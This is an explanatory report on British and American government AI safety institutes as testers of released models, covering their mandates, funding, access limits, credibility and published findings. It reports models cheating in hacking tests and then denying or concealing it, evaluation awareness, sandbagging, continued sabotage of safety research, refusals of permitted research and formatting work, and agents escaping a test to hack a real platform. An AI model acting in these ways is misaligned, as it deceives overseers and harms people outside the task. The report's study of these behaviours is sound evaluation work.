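# Government AI safety institutes as neutral testers of released models

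## Which state bodies test AI models, and what can they test once a model is released?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks they pose. A model is the trained program behind a chatbot or AI agent. Britain set up the first institute in November 2023, and the OECD lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that followed. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also do much of the testing, and the institutes give governments a way to check it.

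The state testers most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test some models before release and others afterwards. Neither sells models or campaigns about them, so people tend to presume that their findings are neutral, which they don't presume of a company's tests of its own product.

### The two institutes

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) began in April 2023 as a small taskforce on AI models. Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent that November, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and its remit changed too.

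The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI, published the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper argued that developers had become better at building powerful systems than anyone was at making them safe, and that the state could not regulate a technology it did not understand. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances by testing AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

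Until 2026 AISI was a directorate of DSIT and an ordinary part of the ministry. DSIT's annual report (DSIT, 2026) listed two parts of the department as functionally independent, and AISI was not one of them. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and his cabinet.

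The American body also dates from 2023, according to *US AISI*, an unsigned wiki page from the EA Crux Project. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, when leading developers had promised to share details of their models voluntarily. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Below, CAISI refers to the body under all three names.

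The center's stated task differs from AISI's in tone and substance. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. The center helps write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty that has no counterpart in AISI's founding paper.

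### Money, staff and powers

When AISI's first chair arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed a single AI researcher. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers eleven months later, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" in October 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Transformer's article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but noted that CAISI's technical talent is widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington.

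Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, mostly because they include different US funds. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66m a year. That is about $89m at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120m to $161m. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15m, counting a $10m congressional appropriation and half of a two-year, $10m loan from a federal modernization fund. On these figures, AISI has about 5.9 times CAISI's funding, which matches Transformer's "almost six times".

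The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) counted only the $10m allocation and called it about one-eighth of the British budget. With a British budget of £66m, the fraction would be closer to one-ninth, so AP probably used a figure nearer $80m. AP does not show its calculation, but it may have used the £240m that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported for AISI in June 2025. Spread over four years, that is £60m a year, or about $80m. Leaving out the loan explains most of the gap between the two ratios.

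The difference in funding may grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m in October. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which was before the US House of Representatives when Transformer wrote about it, would raise CAISI's funding to $20m.

Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to hand over a model or act on a finding, and more money alone would not change that. The British institute's founding paper said that it "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. In the US, Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, whose responsibilities are not set out in any statute. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, does have legal power over developers. In 2026 it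 used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

CAISI may have some indirect leverage through government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports the testing of AI tools when federal agencies buy them, so a seller who wants the contract has a reason to care about the result. In Britain, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The chair's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), came after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

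### Before and after release

A test before release can change what reaches the public. If the tester finds a weakness in the safeguards, the developer can fix it, delay the launch or restrict who can use the model. But the tester depends on the developer, which decides whether to grant access, for how long and to which version, and that version may differ from the one released. NIST said CAISI's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". AISI also has access agreements with the major developers.

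Testing a model after release doesn't require an invitation from its developer. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model or download one that has been published, and the tester examines the same product that people are using. AISI's first published results came from tests it ran on publicly available models in April 2024. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action. AISI found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, worked. By then it had also tested one model before release.

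By the time testers find a problem in a released model, users have already encountered it, and a developer that has published its model for download cannot recall the copies. ABC News compared AI testing with the crash tests of the US highway safety agency, whose researchers drive cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A state body that tests a released model can run tests and publish the results, but it cannot set standards.

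### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn after release depends on its level of access to the model. The lowest level is the public interface, where a tester opens an account, pays the listed price and sends prompts, thousands of them if necessary. It can also connect the model to tools and a simulated computer and record each action the resulting agent takes. This is enough to catch a good deal of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developer or user didn't intend, such as breaking a task's rules or lying about the work. But the developer writes the terms of service and can close the account of a tester who repeatedly asks about nerve agents. It can also alter or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the test.

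Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run a private copy. The developer cannot watch the tests or change the copy partway through. CAISI assessed two Chinese models with open weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, without needing either company's consent. The leading US developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, so state bodies cannot test many of the models that British and American users rely on in this way.

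A third kind of access is access to the full chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while it works. If an agent deletes a log file, this text sometimes shows whether it was tidying up or hiding what it did. Testers can read all of it when a model has open weights, but the developer of a closed model often shows outsiders a summary or nothing, even after release. AISI has partly overcome this limit by agreement. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data access and work on monitoring chains of thought, which an ordinary customer cannot buy.

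Testers also need a version of the model with the safety filters switched off. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, partly because of their training and partly because separate filters screen the traffic. When a model refuses to help with a pathogen, a tester can't tell how much help it could have given. Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version that answers. Testers can try jailbreaks instead, and Beaumont reported that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 found new "universal" jailbreaks. But a jailbroken model may answer less well than an unfiltered one, so the test may understate what the model can do. If the model's weights are open, testers can remove the refusals themselves by retraining it.

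For tests of misbehavior, lacking the unfiltered version is probably a smaller loss than lacking the reasoning text or the developer's usage records, because the public is affected by how the filtered product behaves. According to the founding paper, some of AISI's work on released systems was expected to draw on "usage data and incident reporting", and a tester with only a paid account has neither.

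### What the tests look for

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. For example, AISI's self-replication benchmark, built in 2025, tracks early signs that a model could copy itself to other computers without help. A high score does not mean the model would do so in ordinary use.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. Suppose a tester asks a coding agent to fix a difficult bug, without suggesting that it cheat, and leaves the files used to grade its work in a folder it can edit. The tester runs the job several hundred times and counts how often the agent rewrites the grading files and leaves the bug unfixed. This rate depends heavily on the set-up, including how hard the job is and how clearly the instructions rule out tampering, so it is harder to generalize to everyday use than a capability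 score.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes that harder still. For example, an agent working for an invented company might find a mailbox with eleven messages, all from one morning, one of them proof of fraud. If the model notes in its chain of thought that the scene looks staged and then behaves impeccably, the good result may be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real company. A tester who works through the public interface and cannot see the reasoning might never learn that the model had noticed. Capability tests have a related weakness called sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. AISI has experimented with ways to detect it.

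The two institutes have different mandates for this work. AISI's founding paper lists "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", including deception of human operators, and its current research questions include how reliably AI systems behave as intended. CAISI's task list is nearly all about capabilities and security, and it mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the systems of foreign adversaries. CAISI's work is somewhat broader than that list, since its research blog has covered AI agents cheating in evaluations.

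### Neutral compared with whom?

In 2023 the British government argued for a state tester because the companies that built the most advanced AI systems ran most of the tests on them, and no outsider could verify the results. It said a government could offer tests "independent of commercial pressures", answer to the public for them, and draw on secret knowledge about weapons that private testers lack.

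The argument that state institutes are more neutral because they have no product to sell is strongest when they are compared with developers, who grade products they want to sell. It has some force against contractors, which developers pay to test their models and which may hope for another contract. It is weaker against nonprofits, which also have no product to sell. People who doubt the neutrality of nonprofits usually point to their donors and their convictions about AI risk.

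Governments have their own interests. DSIT wrote that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain, and CAISI's page mentions ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Both bodies have hired from the companies whose models they test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may respect CAISI as a competent tester, or it may be comfortable with a tester that has no power over it.

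The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" alongside the prime minister's call for an international deal. Readers might have taken the same warning as marketing if it came from a developer, or as advocacy if it came from a nonprofit. AISI is part of the government that was calling for the deal, which raises the questions of why anyone should think a state body is neutral and whether it is more neutral than a developer, a contractor or a nonprofit.

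## What makes a tester's report worth believing?

Most people who read that an institute has caught a model lying about its work can't repeat the test, so they have to judge the tester. Five things matter most: the tester's competence, its independence, how much access it had to the model, its freedom to publish, and whether anyone else can check the result. A government institute can do well on some and badly on others.

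### Five tests of credibility

A badly designed test for misbehavior may never give the model a real chance to cheat, or its instructions may be so vague that an honest attempt looks like cheating. A competent tester runs the task many times, reads the record of what the model did, and changes the wording to see whether the result depends on it. CAISI's strong reputation despite its small staff suggests that staff numbers are only a rough guide to competence.

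A tester's independence depends on who pays it, who appoints its leaders, and who can stop its work. Taxpayer funding frees AISI and CAISI from clients and donors, but each answers to a politician who can change its priorities. Even if nobody uses that power, staff may avoid the projects most likely to annoy a superior who could cancel them.

A tester's access limits what it can find. A report on a closed model should specify which version the tester used, which safeguards were on, and whether the tester could read the chain of thought. Access can also weaken independence, because the tester with the most access to a closed model has the most to lose by embarrassing the developer that granted it.

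A tester may be free to investigate anything but still need someone's consent to publish. Delay can do nearly as much harm as a ban, since a finding is of little use to a model's users once the developer has replaced the model. Some results are worth keeping secret, such as a working jailbreak or details of how a model helped with a pathogen. Secrecy is less often justified for misaligned behavior, since a report that an agent claims to have finished work it never did is of very little use to an attacker.

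Finally, other people should be able to check the result. If the tester publishes the prompts, the scoring rules, the model version and the number of runs, anyone who can pay for access to a released model can try to repeat the test. But a developer could also train its next model on the published tasks and improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. A tester can reduce that risk by sharing some tasks only with a second tester.

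Checking can make up for weakness on the other four tests. If outsiders keep reproducing a biased tester's finding, the bias hardly matters for that finding. But outsiders can't check a result they have never heard of, so checking does little about suppressed results.

### What an alarm means, and what silence means

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, helps to separate the harm of suppression from the harm of advocacy. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of models have some bad trait, such as a tendency to tamper with the files used to grade their work. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of the models with the trait and falsely flags 5% of those without it.

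Out of 1,000 models, 300 have the trait. The test flags 240 of these and misses 60. It also flags 35 of the 700 sound models and clears the other 665. If the tester publishes every alarm, 240 of the 275 alarms are correct, so an alarm means about an 87% chance that the model has the trait. If the tester has run the test and published no alarm, the model is one of the 725 that passed. Of those, 60 have the trait, so the chance falls from 30% to about 8%, and a reader can take the lack of an alarm as fairly good news.

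Now suppose that the tester's superiors publish only a quarter of the alarms, chosen at random. The public sees about 60 correct alarms and 9 false ones. The proportion is unchanged, so a model with a published alarm still has about an 87% chance of being bad. About 931 models have no published alarm, and they include the 60 bad models that the test missed and another 180 whose alarms were withheld. A model without a published alarm therefore has about a 26% chance of being bad, only slightly lower than before any testing.

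If *q* is the share of alarms that the tester publishes, the chance of the trait after silence is:

0.3(1 − 0.8*q*) / [0.3(1 − 0.8*q*) + 0.7(1 − 0.05*q*)]

This gives 8% when *q* is 1 and 30% when *q* is 0. For a published alarm the formula is 0.3(0.8*q*) / [0.3(0.8*q*) + 0.7(0.05*q*)], and *q* cancels out.

A tester that is eager to find problems has the opposite fault. Suppose it publishes all its results but raises false alarms on 30% of sound models, perhaps because it counts ambiguous behavior as misconduct. It then raises 210 false alarms along with its 240 correct ones, so a model it flags has only about a 53% chance of having a real problem.

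| Tester | Chance of the trait after a published alarm | Chance of the trait after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes every alarm, 5% false alarms | 87% | 8% |
| Publishes a quarter of its alarms, 5% false alarms | 87% | 26% |
| Publishes every alarm, 30% false alarms | 53% | 11% |
| Publishes every alarm, 5% false alarms, but catches only 40% of bad models | 77% | 21% |

A tester's report is more believable when it goes against the tester's interests. If a government body has reasons to keep quiet about problems with its own country's developers, a damaging report on one of them is still strong evidence, but the lack of such a report is only weak evidence that their models are safe. A campaigning group has reasons to raise alarms, so its admission that it looked hard and found nothing deserves more weight than its warnings. A state tester could have both biases if its government wanted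 rivals' models to look dangerous and domestic ones to look safe.

The last row of the table covers a tester that is honest and free to publish but misses more problems. Evaluation awareness or poor access could cause this. A reader can't easily tell a tester that missed a problem from one that wasn't allowed to report it.

A second tester helps most with false alarms. Suppose another group, with the original 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, retests the 450 models that the eager tester flagged. It would confirm about 192 of the correct alarms and 10 or 11 of the false ones, so an alarm that both testers raise has about a 95% chance of being correct. This assumes that the testers' mistakes are unrelated. If both use the same flawed task, the second result adds much less.

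The better remedy for suppression is for the tester to announce every model it tests and publish the clean results too. A missing result would then suggest that an alarming one had been withheld.

In real cases, officials who withhold alarms are unlikely to choose them at random. If they hold back the shakier ones, a published alarm is more than 87% likely to be correct. If they hold back the most serious ones, the public record makes the problem look milder than it is. Error rates are also hard to establish for tests of misaligned behavior, because nobody has a reliable list of which models have a given trait.

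### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Pollution is easier to study in this respect because a second team can measure the same chimney again. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, a private firm that visited three times a year and sent its readings to the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false readings could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an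 audit (about $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group carried on as before, choosing their auditors and paying them directly. For the other 233, the researchers changed the rules in four ways:

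- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

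Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants, and these readings did not affect anyone's pay. Auditors had reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The rechecks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the rechecks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance.

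Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Several audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution where the researchers assigned and paid them, so better auditors cannot explain the change. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

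Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

This is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own tester. AISI and CAISI don't depend on developers' fees, so they avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted the control group's audits. But a developer can still turn away a state tester before release, much as a plant in Gujarat could drop a strict auditor.

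The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether a government salary makes a tester honest. The auditors that Duflo and colleagues studied were all private firms, and the central pool was money the researchers had raised for the study. Gujarat already had state inspectors, and the High Court set up the audit scheme because people thought inspections were failing to enforce the pollution standards. If anything, that history is a reason not to trust a tester just because the state employs it.

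The experiment also introduced the reforms together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomize its timing. State funding provides something like the flat fee, but not the surprise rechecks or a reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues thought that higher pay would have changed little without the rechecks.

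The Gujarat experiment differs from AI testing in two other ways. First, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks, but there is no agreed true rate at which an AI agent deceives its users, so it would be hard to pay testers for accuracy. Second, the pressure on Gujarat's auditors came from the plants, while a state tester is more likely to face pressure from its own government, which the experiment did not examine. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects might weaken if the rechecking colleges began to collude with the auditors.

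### Whom people trust

Polls can show how many people presume that a state tester is neutral, but not whether that presumption is right. Several polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the public favors government testers less strongly than one might expect.

In the most relevant poll, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety before release. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% said independent experts should, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. Their party figures are for a different question, on which 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security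 even if development slows.

Other American polls rank the three groups in the same order when the question is about decisions. Anthropic (2026) published a YouGov survey, run in November and December 2025, that asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used. Independent experts came first at 43%, compared with 20% for the federal government and 15% for AI companies. As an AI company, Anthropic had no obvious reason to want that result.

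It isn't clear where AISI or CAISI would fall on these lists, because each employs technical experts but is part of a government. A state institute may satisfy people who prefer independent experts for their expertise, but probably not those who want distance from politicians.

Poll answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 US adults on 18–19 June, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over the safety of a new model. It asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In the same poll, 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent, third-party evaluators before deployment.

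Party affected whether people trusted the government or Anthropic much more than it affected their support for outside review. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 38% of Republicans trusted the government and 9% trusted Anthropic, and Republicans were the most likely group to side with the government. Support for outside review was 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans. Republicans may have trusted the government because a Republican administration was in office, in which case the figures could shift after an election even if CAISI's work stayed the same.

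Naming a politician can also change how people answer a survey. Verasight asked about a plan to make AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders was the sponsor. Support among Republicans was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation commissioned, may have had the same effect in reverse. It told 750 Republican voters in May that President Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. Some 47% supported the plan strongly and 30% somewhat, but the question offered no other tester. The same goes for the Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, which reported on a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which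 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4% were opposed. Both results show strong demand for testing but are weak evidence that people prefer a government tester to an independent one.

When pollsters do offer alternatives, enthusiasm for the government drops. RAND, a US research organization, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* that "none of the above" was the most common answer. Among the institutions listed, multinational and public-private partnerships were more popular than the US government alone. Running an AI system is a different job from testing one, so the survey is only indirect evidence about trust in CAISI.

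*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, covered 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. People over 55 leaned toward the regulator and those aged 18 to 44 toward the companies. AISI is neither an independent regulator nor an AI developer. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just companies, could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm, which AISI has no power to do.

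The institute ran another poll in late 2025, of 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported the results while arguing for stricter regulation. In the poll, 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% said it was important that AI regulation be independent. But 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Evidently, many Britons who want the companies checked also have doubts about the government. GovAI's review of earlier surveys, *What does the public think about AI*, similarly found that trust in governments to manage AI well is often not high.

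None of these answers is good evidence of whether AISI or CAISI deserves trust. The questions refer to "the government", "independent experts" or "a regulator", and few respondents can know who signs off an institute's reports or how many of its findings stay private. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator, the auditors and the plants had all seen how the system worked. They told the researchers before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable, and the rechecks confirmed it.

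## What have the institutes found about misbehavior in released models?

The institutes' published results are better evidence of their worth than any poll, and most of the results on misaligned behavior come from AISI. It has measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests, looked for sabotage of safety research, and studied what makes models act against instructions. In July 2026, AISI also lost control of a test, and the agents in the test acted against real people. CAISI has written about cheating too, but mainly as a problem for people who run tests.

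### Cheating in AISI's hacking tests

On 21 July 2026 AISI reported how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer network, by methods such as exploiting a security flaw. The model may hack only the target, and only in ways the rules allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a route the task should not permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. A model can cheat in this sense without meaning to deceive anyone. Nobody prompted the five models to cheat.

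AISI put the rates in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the model tried to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, and the other models' percentages are consistent with the same number of runs. At that sample size, chance alone could shift each rate by two or three percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may not be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and thinks the differences come largely from how each developer trains its models. That explanation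 is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

Models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the machine they were running on), or probed the testing software to try to make it leak the answer. Some tried several of these in one run.

To find the cheating, AISI had another language model read the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and label suspect actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. But they are lower bounds only if the monitor rarely mistakes honest work for cheating, which an outsider can't easily judge.

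Asking the models whether they had cheated was a poor way to detect cheating, because they did not consistently admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' chains of thought often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides at each step how much reasoning to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning, despite having an agreement with OpenAI.

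The rates are weak evidence of how often these models would cheat at ordinary work. Testers tell a model to break into systems and give it the tools, and some of the tasks are very hard. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet gives the model less reason and opportunity to cheat, but is also less likely to check the record afterwards.

### Cheating in CAISI's tests

CAISI reported the same problem about eight months earlier, at the end of November 2025. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past tests. The tool found models that had looked up answers online, disabled the checks in a programming task, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

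CAISI found mostly low rates of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software, models succeeded by finding newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of the records and by disabling checks in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models must exploit known security flaws. These figures cannot be compared with AISI's, because CAISI counted only cheating that worked and AISI counted every attempt.

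Some of the behavior CAISI counted as cheating was arguably not misbehavior. Hamin and Edelman define cheating to include exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it, even if no rule forbids the shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench instructions did not tell models not to look up the answers, so a model that searched for them may have been following its instructions.

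NIST's *Background*, a chapter of the same write-up, makes this choice explicit by stating that the tester's intent, not the model's, matters when judging whether a test is valid. It calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction "a separate and important issue" but does not discuss it further. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes CAISI's testing in March 2026 in terms of capabilities and security, which is consistent with the center's task list.

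Neither Hamin and Edelman's overview nor the chapter on practices names the models that cheated or their developers, though CAISI does name the Chinese models it assesses. CAISI's work on cheating is therefore of little use to someone choosing between American models. It is much more useful to other testers, because it explains how to write clearer rules and how to check an AI reviewer's judgments. CAISI also said it was taking its coding tests offline and limiting internet access in its hacking tests to software downloads and approved websites. AISI had reason to regret not taking the same precautions.

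### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safer. A misaligned model could do that work badly on purpose, and the company might not notice. AISI first tested for this in November 2025. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) added OpenAI's GPT-5.

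In each test, one model acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, and a second model, always Sonnet 4.5, simulates everything around it, including colleagues' messages and the results of the assistant's commands. AISI built the simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, and added a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So a government test of Anthropic's models relied heavily on Anthropic's own tool and model. Anyone can inspect Petri, but Sonnet 4.5 might miss faults it shares with the tested models.

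The team built each scenario from four choices:

- the purpose of the research, which might be to make a model less inclined to protect itself, or something harmless such as improving its math
- the job, such as writing training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a monitor for the company's traffic
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or some other model
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

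An assistant could protect itself by, for example, writing training data that didn't work. Another AI model graded the runs and flagged a few as sabotage. People then read a sample of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the assistant had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues concluded that none of the four models had sabotaged the research.

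They did find many refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often declined to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The stated reason was sometimes an objection to the research's aim, for instance that a model should be able to report wrongdoing, and sometimes that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. An open refusal may be inconvenient, but unlike sabotage it doesn't mislead anyone.

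The test caused some of these refusals. AISI had told the simulating model to look for misalignment by convincing the assistant that the task was against its interests, and the simulating model sometimes made a harmless task objectionable. For example, a task about improving math performance became one about doing students' homework for them. Refusals also happened outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help AISI's staff format some text for the study, on the grounds that the research involved deception.

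#### Did the models know?

Evaluation awareness is the main difficulty with the result. The Opus 4.5 snapshot mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unaware of being tested.

Souly and colleagues also asked the Claude models directly to tell simulated work from real work, using records of AISI staff's Claude Code sessions as the real examples. On ordinary coding jobs the best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing. The models identified the sabotage scenarios much more easily because the requests were unusually sensitive. The team thinks this may be hard to avoid, since a high-stakes job that companies don't yet give to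 AI is good reason to suspect a test.

The paper acknowledges that a clean result proves little. A model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of getting away with it, or only after some trigger that the tests didn't include. The tests covered a limited set of scenarios and one kind of harm. The grader was also hard to tune because the researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune it on. As a result, nobody knows what share of sabotaging models the test would catch.

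#### The second round

In April 2026 AISI published a larger round of tests, with 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, none of the models began sabotage, and the refusals had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If each scenario is treated as one independent trial, this result is still compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%. When asked, all four models could tell the scenarios from real use.

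AISI added a test in which the sabotage had already begun. A separate model wrote the first part of a job, including reasoning that expressed an intent to sabotage it, and the tested model had to continue from there. The right response was to point out the problem and fix it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6, and 0% for Opus 4.7.

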